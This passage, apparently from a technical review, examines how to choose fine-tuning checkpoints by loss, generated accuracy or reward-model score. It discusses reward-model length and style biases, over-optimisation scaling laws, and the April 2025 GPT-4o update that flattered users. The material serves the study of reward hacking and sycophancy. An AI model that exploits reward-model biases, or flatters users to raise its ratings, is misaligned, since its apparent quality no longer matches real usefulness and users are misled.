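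| Task and rule | Gain over loss | Gain over final checkpoint | Gain from more held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, generated accuracy | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) |
| Mathematics, loss | | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Commonsense, generated accuracy | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) |
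| Commonsense, agreement | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) |
| Commonsense, loss | | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) |

The mathematics rows cover 60 runs and the commonsense rows cover 12. Chang and colleagues fixed the whole procedure before training the commonsense runs and chose their checkpoints before looking at any test results, so the pattern is less likely to come from choices made after seeing the data.

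Both rules based on generated answers clearly beat loss. But the gain over loss is just the gain over the final checkpoint minus the loss rule's own gain, which is negative:

$$H_r = G_r - G_{\text{loss}}$$

For generated accuracy on mathematics, the advantage over loss is $0.01 - (-0.70) = 0.71$. Almost all of it comes from loss selecting worse checkpoints than the last one, and very little comes from finding a better checkpoint than the last one.

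An interval that includes zero still limits how large the average gain can plausibly be, though it doesn't prove that two rules are equally good. For generated accuracy on mathematics, the upper end is a gain of about a third of a point over the final checkpoint. Results also varied between settings. The 60 runs cover 19 combinations of model, task and training method, and selecting by generated accuracy did better than using the final checkpoint in 9 of them and worse in 10.

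In the third comparison, ten times as much held-out data barely improved selection by loss on mathematics, so its errors weren't mainly due to a small sample. Selection by generated accuracy does get worse with small samples. With only 32 examples, the selected checkpoints were 0.31 points worse than the final checkpoint, although the interval, from −0.71 to 0.06, just includes zero. Selecting with a very small set of prompts may therefore be worse than using the final checkpoint.

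Across the main set of 75 runs, which includes commonsense tasks, the checkpoint selected by validation loss scored 0.76 points below the final checkpoint. In a further test, Chang and colleagues reused 12 runs on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with 1,024 new held-out questions. The gap there was 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.97 to 1.36. Selecting by generated accuracy scored 0.45 points higher than selecting by loss, but that interval also included zero. These runs cover only four combinations of model and task, so they can't confirm or contradict the main result.

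### Gains that disappear on new questions

On the full set of test questions, the most accurate checkpoint of each run was on average 0.97 points better than the final one. This looks like a gain that a good enough selection rule could collect. Chang and colleagues tested whether it was real by splitting the test questions in half:

1. Divide the test questions into two halves at random.
2. Find the checkpoint that is most accurate on the first half.
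3. Measure how far it beats the final checkpoint on the first half.
4. Measure how far the same checkpoint beats the final one on the second half.
5. Swap the halves, repeat everything for 200 random splits, and average.

The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points (interval −0.22 to 0.34) on the other half.

The gain on the first half could not have been negative, because the selected checkpoint was chosen for having the highest accuracy on those same questions, and the final checkpoint was one of the candidates. This would be true even if all the checkpoints were equally good.

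A gain like the measured one could arise by chance, without any real difference in quality between checkpoints. Suppose that a run has ten equally good checkpoints and that, for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions. On 660 questions, about half of the GSM8K test set, the difference between two checkpoints' scores then has a standard error of 1.2 points. The highest-scoring of the ten would beat the final checkpoint by about 1.3 points on average. The 10% is an invented figure, so this is only a rough estimate.

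Checkpoint agreement showed the same effect on a smaller scale. It beat the final checkpoint by 0.28 points on the half of the questions used for choosing and scored 0.03 points lower on the other half. The rule uses no correct answers, but choosing checkpoints on a set of questions still inflated their scores on those questions. The highest reward score in a run is inflated in the same way.

### What carries over to reward scores

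None of Chang and colleagues' rules uses a reward model, so their results bear on the third question only by analogy. For mathematics, generated accuracy is close to an ideal selection rule because it measures exactly what the test measures, on different questions. Yet it had no demonstrable advantage over the final checkpoint. A reward score would add its own errors to the same sampling noise, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on these runs.

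Selecting checkpoints by reward-model score may help more in open-ended writing than in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Essays can differ in accuracy, tone, length and how well they follow the instruction, and any of these could change during training. Checkpoint agreement also has no simple equivalent for essays, since no two checkpoints write the same one, but a reward model can compare answers that have no wording in common. None of the studies described here tests whether this leads to better choices than keeping the final checkpoint.

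Researchers could test selection by reward score using Chang and colleagues' design, with human judgments in place of exact answers. For each of many runs, they would choose the checkpoint with the best reward score on one set of prompts, then have people compare its answers with the final checkpoint's on another set. If the chosen checkpoint is the final one, the gain is zero and no judgments are needed. The number of runs would matter as much as the number of judgments, because a rule can help in one setting and hurt in another, as selection by generated accuracy did.

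### When the final checkpoint is a weak baseline

The final checkpoint did well in these experiments partly because the learning rate fell during training. Chang and colleagues lowered it steadily, and the HotpotQA runs used a half-cosine schedule. Under both schedules, the last updates are small, so the model changes little near the end. InstructGPT's supervised runs also used a falling learning rate.

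Using the final checkpoint is riskier when the learning rate stays constant. O'Neill and colleagues repeated some of their Qwen3-8B runs without lowering the rate during training. At the learning rate that normally worked best, validation loss was about 0.04 higher than when the rate was lowered. At three times that rate, each run ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 higher than at its best checkpoint. An increase of 1.7 means the typical probability of a reference token fell by a factor of more than five. Since these runs lasted only one epoch, repeated training on the same examples can't explain the rise, and the final models were almost certainly damaged. Any sensible selection rule, including validation loss, would have avoided them.

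The final checkpoint can also have a specific fault that average scores miss. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. The model was trained to imitate a larger model's shortened versions, so loss measured its agreement with the larger model, not its usefulness to the agent. Its developers therefore decided not to use loss to choose when to stop training. They compared five checkpoints on 100 held-out examples, and all five were within three points of one another at deciding what to drop.

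The final checkpoint's wording was closest to the larger model's, but it left out the least. On one diagnostic example, it also shortened text more at a setting meant to shorten it less. The developers released an earlier checkpoint, from step 2,000, because it was the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. With only four tests to separate five similar models, luck may have played a part in that result. But the reversed setting was a definite fault, and the developers would have missed it by looking only at averages.

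### Choosing a checkpoint and stopping a run

These comparisons all assume that training has finished and every checkpoint is available. But people often use the measure that selects a checkpoint to decide when to stop training as well. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't stop me now* that this can change which measure is best.

They worked with classifiers, which assign each input to a category and write no text. They trained small networks on 26 datasets of tabular data and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two collections of images. For each run, they picked a checkpoint either by a validation loss or by the measure they ultimately cared about, such as accuracy. They then calculated how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one in the complete run:

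$$\Delta = \frac{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{chosen}}}{m_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $m$ is accuracy, or another measure of correct classification, on test data. If the best checkpoint is 80% accurate and the chosen one 76%, the shortfall is 4/80, or 5%. As with the best-checkpoint column in the HotpotQA table, $m_{\text{best}}$ is partly due to luck, which makes the shortfall too large in absolute terms. But luck raises $m_{\text{best}}$ equally for every rule.

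When training ran to the end, choosing by the target measure often did as well as choosing by loss, or better, but it sometimes did worse when the measure was also used to decide when to stop. Apicella and colleagues used a common stopping rule, which ends training after a fixed number of epochs without improvement, in their case 20. No measure was best in every setting. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence for choosing by loss, but the current results are more mixed.

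One likely reason is that accuracy moves in steps. The smallest of the tabular datasets has 1,000 examples, which leaves about 135 for validation, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.74 percentage points. Accuracy can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the model is still improving, and the stopping rule doesn't count a tie as progress. Loss changes a little with every update, so a stopping rule based on loss is less likely to end the run while accuracy is level.

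Classifiers don't generate long answers, and each input has one correct category, so several reasons that loss misleads for language models don't apply to them. The warning about stopping still applies to language models, though for them loss may be the measure that leads to stopping too soon. In the *Instruct-SkillMix* run, a rule that waited three epochs for the loss to improve would have ended training after epoch 5, before the epoch-11 checkpoint was produced.

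## When the reward score picks the wrong checkpoint

Whether choosing by reward score helps or hurts depends on how closely the score correlates with true quality across the checkpoints of a single run. None of the experiments so far measured this correlation.

### The gain from keeping the highest scorer

Suppose a run leaves $T$ checkpoints. Let true quality be the human win rate against a fixed opponent, and let $\sigma_Q$ be its standard deviation across the checkpoints. If reward score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, a checkpoint whose score is $z$ standard deviations above the run's average is on average $\rho\,\sigma_Q z$ better than the run's average checkpoint. The highest scorer's expected $z$ is $e_T$, the expected maximum of $T$ standard normal draws, so

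$$\text{expected gain over an average checkpoint} = \rho\,\sigma_Q\,e_T$$

The value of $e_T$ is about 1.54 for 10 checkpoints, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. With 16 checkpoints and a spread of 3 win-rate points, a correlation of 0.7 gives a gain of 3.7 points and a correlation of 0.2 gives 1.1. A correlation of −0.3 gives a loss of 1.6 points, which is worse than picking at random.

The final checkpoint is usually harder to beat than the average one. If it is 2 points better than average, selecting by reward score beats it by 1.7 points at a correlation of 0.7 but falls short by 0.9 at a correlation of 0.2. The break-even correlation is $2/(3 \times 1.77)$, or about 0.38. Below that, selecting by reward score does worse than always keeping the final checkpoint, even if the score is informative.

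Checkpoints in a run follow a trend and aren't independent draws, but the highest score can be about as far above the mean in either case. If the score rises in a straight line over 16 checkpoints, the last one is 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, compared with an expected 1.77 for the highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution.

Random scoring errors average out over more prompts, and they only pull the correlation between reward score and checkpoint quality towards zero. The correlation becomes negative only if the reward model systematically gives higher scores to worse checkpoints.

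A single run has too few checkpoints to give a precise estimate of the correlation between reward score and human win rate. Even if a team knew the exact human win rate of all 16 checkpoints and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.8. Reward-model benchmarks don't measure this correlation either. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers from one fine-tuned model. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. But Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Neither test ranks checkpoints from one run, so the practical approach is to look for the errors most likely to lower the correlation.

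### Longer answers

Favoring longer text is the best-documented of these errors. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. Across all the edits, people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the gap between them grew from about one point to nearly 14, with people preferring the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model 62.6%.

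Reward models' bias toward longer answers starts in their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. One likely reason is that a reward model can detect length in every pair but can't always identify the correct answer.

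Supervised checkpoints can differ in length simply because training changes how much they write. Suppose a late checkpoint's answers are on average 60 tokens longer than an early one's and slightly worse, by an amount worth 0.2 on the reward model's scale. Suppose also that the reward model adds 0.5 for every 100 extra tokens. On 1,000 prompts, the results might look like this:

| Late checkpoint's answer | Prompts | True difference in quality | Difference in reward score |
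|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 300 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 60 tokens longer | 400 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 120 tokens longer | 300 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The late checkpoint wins by 0.1, although people would prefer the early one's answers about 55% of the time.

The check is to compare the checkpoints at equal length. The simplest version uses only prompts on which the two answers have about the same length, as in the first row. A version that uses all the prompts fits a line to the score differences,

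$$d_i = a + b\,\ell_i$$

where $d_i$ is the late checkpoint's lead in score on prompt $i$ and $\ell_i$ is how many more tokens it wrote. The intercept $a$ estimates its lead at equal length, here −0.2. If the late checkpoint's answers are nearly always longer, there are few equal-length pairs to check the line against and the estimate is mostly extrapolation.

A longer answer may also be better because it contains more information. Stiennon and colleagues' best model wrote longer summaries than the human references, and controlling for length lowered its win rate against them by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Most of the model's advantage therefore remained. If the ranking of two checkpoints flips at equal length, people should read both sets of answers before deciding that the extra length is worthless.

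The check also leaves other biases in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It reports that adding a length correction to training didn't prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which may be a reason to be more careful with a small reward model.

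### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A version with the same mistake, padded with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

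One benchmark tests whether reward models prefer correct answers regardless of style. Each test pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, usually written by the same model, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs. The reward model with the best overall accuracy was right on 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. On hard pairs, its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming, compared with 50% for guessing.

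The problem persists in newer work. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a widely used preference dataset, and its accuracy was 87.6% on easy pairs, 70.6% on normal pairs and 42.4% on hard pairs. They then estimated how each training comparison affected these results, reweighted the comparisons, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs but fell by 14.0 points on easy pairs and 1.5 points on normal pairs, so the new model had become less biased towards elaborate style without getting better at recognising correct answers.

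A smaller style bias can still matter a great deal when comparing checkpoints. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint answer 1,000 questions. On 120 only the early one is right, on 80 only the late one is right, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong. The early checkpoint is therefore 4 points more accurate. If the late checkpoint always writes in a more elaborate style, the reward model faces a hard pair whenever only the early one is right and an easy pair whenever only the late one is. The table applies Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures to the 200 questions on which the checkpoints differ:

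| Reward model | Accuracy when only the early checkpoint is right | Accuracy when only the late checkpoint is right | Questions on which the late checkpoint scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4% | 87.6% | 139 of 200 |
| After reweighting | 56.6% | 73.6% | 111 of 200 |
| No style bias (hypothetical) | 70.6% | 70.6% | 92 of 200 |

Only the hypothetical reward model in the last row ranks the early checkpoint first, though its average accuracy over the two kinds of pair is just 5 points or so higher than the other two models'. Real checkpoints rarely differ in style as much as the answers to the benchmark's chat questions, where the concise answers average about 40 tokens and the incorrect answers with headings and lists average almost 500. Neighbouring checkpoints are more like the normal pairs, and the risk of picking the wrong checkpoint is greatest when comparing the start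 of a run with its end.

Reward models have improved at recognising correct answers. RewardBench 2 asks a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results was a newer version of the one that led on RM-Bench. The two versions are built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and they scored as follows:

| Skill | Older version | Newer version |
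|---|---|---|
| Avoiding factual errors | 69.9% | 84.6% |
| Following precise instructions, such as avoiding a given letter | 42.5% | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 77.6% |

These gains make a wrong choice less likely, but a third of the precise-instruction tests still went wrong.

The same benchmark tests whether the reward model has arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Such a preference does no harm on a single answer, but if a late checkpoint consistently answers "red" and the reward model favours "red", the checkpoint scores higher on every such prompt without being any better.

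A confident tone may raise scores in the same way, but there is less evidence for this. In *Lecture 9* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert lists wordy, confident-sounding answers among the symptoms of over-optimisation, but he doesn't measure how much a confident tone raises the score. He also objects to treating all style as a flaw, because people find well-organised answers easier to use.

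Developers can avoid choosing a less accurate checkpoint by testing correctness directly on prompts with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems with a numerical result, programming tasks with automatic tests, or instructions that a short script can check. In the example above, grading the 1,000 answers from each checkpoint would show the 4-point difference with a standard error of 1.4 points, which is strong enough evidence to overrule the reward score. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, had checkpoints that did better on chat benchmarks judged by a language model, but released one with higher scores in mathematics, programming and reasoning. Such tests are of little use for judging essays or advice, so they are better for rejecting a checkpoint that has lost accuracy than for ranking all of them.

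### Criteria that changed after the comparisons

A reward model learns the criteria labelers used to compare outputs. If the final evaluation uses different criteria, even a perfect reward model may score the wrong checkpoint highest.

The reward score could have picked the wrong checkpoint for InstructGPT, because its labelers prioritized helpfulness in the training data but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, they favored the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice.

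How much this matters depends on whether the checkpoints trade one quality for another. Suppose quality during training is 70% helpfulness and 30% truthfulness, and the final evaluation reverses those weights. Write $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, and let $r$ be the correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness across the checkpoints. If both vary by the same amount, the correlation between the two overall measures of quality is

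$$\rho = \frac{2ab + r(a^2 + b^2)}{a^2 + b^2 + 2abr}$$

The table combines this with the gain formula, using 16 checkpoints and a spread of 3 points in final quality. It assumes that the reward model measures the old criteria without error.

| Correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness | Correlation between old and new quality | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | +4.8 points |
| 0 | 0.72 | +3.8 points |
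| −0.5 | 0.35 | +1.9 points |
| −0.8 | −0.18 | −1.0 points |

Selecting checkpoints by reward score instead of validation loss does serious harm only if later checkpoints become more helpful largely by becoming less truthful, for instance by confidently answering questions that earlier checkpoints admitted they couldn't answer. If later checkpoints become both more helpful and more truthful, the switch hardly matters. OpenAI's researchers don't report helpfulness and truthfulness for successive checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

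The mix of comparisons used in training can change what a reward model measures, even when the instructions stay the same. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models whose scores tracked different qualities. The scores of the most accurate one, trained on comparisons with the full range of agreement, had a Kendall correlation of 0.74 with expert ratings of relevance but only 0.35 with ratings of factual consistency. For the model trained on the comparisons with the most agreement, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.75. A team worried about invented facts would do better with the second model, although it was less accurate overall. The figures have no error bars and the training sets were small, so the exact values are not very reliable.

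One possible check is a reward model that scores different qualities separately, such as correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues tested one with 340 billion parameters. It separated good answers from bad ones on safety questions, but their correctness scores largely overlapped in mathematics and programming. A more dependable check is to have people compare answers from an early and a late checkpoint under the current instructions. If their judgments differ from the reward model's mainly on truthfulness, the team needs new comparisons, because scoring more prompts with the old reward model would repeat the mistake.

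### Answers unlike the training data

A reward model can also misjudge answers that differ from those it was trained on. Suppose its training answers ran from 50 to 200 tokens, and the longer ones were usually better because they left less out. The reward model may learn that longer is better and give a high score to a checkpoint that writes 600-token answers, even though the extra text is repetition. Unlike an ordinary length bias, this rule was correct on the training data, so held-out comparisons from the same source wouldn't expose it.

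Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one supervised model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. Reward models with moderate and high benchmark scores gave similar results if they came from the same model family as the supervised model and had trained on prompts similar to those used in the reinforcement learning. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different family, even if it had one of the best benchmark scores. Mismatched prompts also hurt performance, but less.

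The mismatch did much less harm when the reward models only picked the best of 16 answers from the unchanged supervised model, and the benchmark score remained a good guide there. Ranking supervised checkpoints is more like this second task, because the answers come from models that never trained against the reward model. A reward model from another family is therefore a reason to check the ranking, but not by itself a reason to reject it. The results on news summaries described earlier also support this, since reward models trained only on Reddit posts agreed with labelers there nearly as often as another labeler did.

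A team can check the reward model by measuring its agreement with people separately for early and late checkpoints. For example, it could collect 300 human comparisons between pairs of answers from early checkpoints and another 300 from late ones. If the reward model agrees with people on 70% of the early pairs and 60% of the late pairs, the drop is about 2.6 standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. A drop of 5 points would be too small to detect with samples of this size. Even a reward model that is equally accurate on both sets could score the late checkpoint's style higher, so some comparisons should pair an early answer with a late one.

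### Over-optimisation

The failures described so far can occur even if nobody has tried to raise the reward score. Over-optimisation occurs when someone pushes the score so hard that it keeps rising while quality falls. Lambert explains that this differs from ordinary overfitting because the reward score also rises on held-out prompts. Checking the reward score on new prompts therefore doesn't reveal it.

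Stiennon and colleagues showed this with human labelers. They trained several summarisation models against one reward model, letting some depart further than others from the original supervised model. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with human-written references. They liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less as optimisation grew stronger, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. At the strongest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

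Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in more detail. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its output the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of the labels. They then raised the proxy score either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

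They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$ over the new model's own answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ sampling,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The gold score's gain closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The gold score peaks at $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and at a fraction $x$ of that distance it has reached $2x - x^2$ of its maximum gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, which corresponds to about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on more comparisons generally did too, but less consistently.

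Two kinds of error account for the shape. Suppose first that the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. A fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)} = \rho^2$$

of any lead in the proxy score is then real. This leads back to the selection formula. With a correlation of 0.7 and a spread of 3 points, the winner among 16 checkpoints appears to lead the average by about 7.6 points, of which 49%, or 3.7 points, is real. The gain is smaller than it looks, but under this kind of error a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The researchers attribute the fall after the peak mainly to the other kind of error, which arises when optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

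"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a reward model's output as its gold score, so it measures how a proxy departs from another reward model. It doesn't measure the additional difference between that reward model and real people. Stiennon and colleagues' curve is based on human judgments, but it covers only one early reward model and one task.

### Why one choice applies little pressure

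These curves are not reliable forecasts for checkpoint selection, because reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward score, while supervised fine-tuning never uses the score. The fine-tuned checkpoints have therefore had no chance to learn which odd phrases or formats the reward model overrates. The person selecting can only choose among the checkpoints the run has produced.

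By a rough count, best-of-16 sampling adds 1.8 nats of KL divergence for each prompt, because it makes a new choice every time, or about 1,800 nats over 1,000 prompts. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints adds $\ln 16$, or 2.8 nats, compared with picking one at random, and it does so once for all prompts together. The summarisation models that Stiennon and colleagues use to illustrate over-optimisation had a KL divergence of 250. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that different methods get different amounts of improvement from the same KL divergence, and reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-$n$ does. These ratios are therefore only a rough guide, but the gap is very large.

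Even best-of-16 would usually fall before the peak in the gold score. If the peak were at $n = 1{,}000$, for example, best-of-16 would achieve about 80% of the maximum gain under the formula, and the gold score would still be rising with $n$.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives an upper limit on the expected gain from such a choice. It models optimisation as choosing among independent, normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, and proves that the expected gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality and $K$ is the KL divergence. With $K = \ln 16$ and a spread of 3 points, the limit is 7.1 points. The selection formula gives 5.3 points for a perfect reward score, which is below the limit.

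In the same theoretical model, the amount of training data for the reward model sets a second limit, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise this limit by about 12%. Experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers fitted this pattern well. The theoretical model allows for noisy labels but not for labelers who consistently favour long answers, so it does not account for the biases described above.

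Choosing from only a few checkpoints doesn't make up for a bad correlation. If the correlation is −0.3 and the spread is 3 points, choosing the higher-scoring of just two checkpoints loses half a point on average.

### Repeated sweeps and reused reward models

The argument that selection applies little pressure is strongest when a team chooses once from a single run, but many teams repeat the process. Seven learning rates with 16 checkpoints each give 112 candidates, which raises the expected maximum $e_T$ from 1.77 to about 2.55. The reward score then has 44% more influence on the outcome, whether that helps or hurts. The increase is still modest because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates.

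Selection pressure grows much faster if each sweep builds on the last. For example, a team might choose the best of 16 models, design the next 16 around the winner's settings and data, and repeat this for ten rounds. If each new group varies as much as the first and is centred on the previous winner, the score rises by 1.77 standard deviations per round, or almost 18 in total. Choosing once among 160 models would raise it by about 2.7. Real sweeps gain less, because the winner's settings account for only part of its high score. But if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores and each round adds 30 tokens, the answers end up 300 tokens longer, perhaps well outside the range on which the reward model was trained.

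The two methods in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments differ in the same way. Best-of-$n$ sampling searches near a fixed starting model, and its KL divergence from that model grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

The argument that supervised fine-tuning doesn't push the reward score up is also weaker if the team used the same reward model to choose example answers for the fine-tuning data. The checkpoints then learn to imitate answers that the reward model overrates, which raises their scores, though less directly than reinforcement learning would.

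The winning checkpoint's reward score is not evidence that selection worked, because the highest score among 16 checkpoints is expected to be 1.77 standard deviations above average whether the score's correlation with quality is 0.7, 0.2 or −0.3. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes the part of its lead that was due to chance, but it doesn't correct the reward model's biases.

A second reward model that had no part in training or selection provides a better check. Lambert describes how researchers at Anthropic did this for reinforcement learning in 2022. They split their comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised against one and scored the results with both. For checkpoint selection, the second reward model would score both the selected checkpoint and the final one. If the selected checkpoint doesn't score higher, its lead under the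 first reward model probably came from an error specific to that model.

Agreement between the two reward models is harder to interpret. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with quality and their errors are unrelated, their scores have a correlation of 0.49, and the first model's top checkpoint should score about 0.87 standard deviations above average on the second. A larger lead could mean that both models are very good, or that they share a bias. Two halves of one dataset reflect the same labelers' preference for long answers, so the second reward model should be trained on other people's comparisons and preferably start from a different base model. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so splitting a small dataset may produce two poor ones.

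Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model between sweeps also helps. For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate that dividing the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. They derived this from their fitted curve under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it. Retraining would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers, but not the loss from random noise in the scores.

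### Human ratings of the finalists

All of these checks can miss a problem that nobody thought to look for, so the last step is to have people compare the leading candidates with the final checkpoint. The reward score can narrow the candidates to two or three. Testing three would take about 3,200 judgments for a margin of error of about three points either way, a fifth of the number needed for all 15 checkpoints of the Mistral run.

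Raters should compare each finalist's answers with the final checkpoint's on the same prompts, following the current instructions and without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the highest scorer wins 56% of these comparisons, selection has probably helped. If it wins 51%, the data can't distinguish it from the final checkpoint. A good checkpoint that the reward score ranked tenth won't be among the finalists, so it is worth adding one checkpoint from a different stage of the run if the score shows signs of a strong bias.

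Human preferences can also favor the wrong things. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with and praised users excessively, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users in trial comparisons preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. That failure came from reinforcement learning, but a supervised checkpoint could have the same fault despite a high preference rate. Raters should therefore be able to comment on what bothers them about an answer, and someone should read those comments before the checkpoint goes into use.

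## Choosing a checkpoint that will be trained further

Many teams follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or with training on human comparisons. The checkpoint whose answers people like best may not become the best model after this further training. Reinforcement learning makes the better of a model's own answers more likely, so it can't improve the model much if the model answers a prompt nearly the same way every time.

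### One attempt or sixteen

Suppose checkpoint A solves half of a set of problems with a probability of 0.5 each and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves every problem with a probability of 0.2. The chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, averaged over the problems, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5^k)$ for A and $1 - 0.8^k$ for B:

| Attempts per problem | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
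|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 36% |
| 4 | 46.9% | 59.0% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 97.2% |

A is ahead with one or two attempts and B is ahead with three or more, so a user who asks once is better off with A.

B looks much better for reinforcement learning. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for mathematics and programming, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of 16, about 97% of B's groups contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 50% of A's. If training made each checkpoint always solve the problems it can now solve sometimes, A would end up solving 50% of the problems and B 100%. Real training doesn't get that far, and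 training on one problem can help with another, so the actual gap would be smaller.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give a threshold of 8.3% for groups of eight answers. If the chance of solving a problem is lower than that, more than half of the groups contain no correct answer, because $(1 - 0.083)^8$ is about 0.5. They warn that the highest-scoring supervised checkpoint can be the worst one for reinforcement learning.

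A mean reward score has the same limitation. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, checkpoint A's mean is 0.25 and checkpoint B's is 0.20. Drawing 16 answers per problem only measures those means more precisely. Averaging just the highest of the 16 scores on each problem recovers the missing information, giving 0.50 for A and 0.97 for B.

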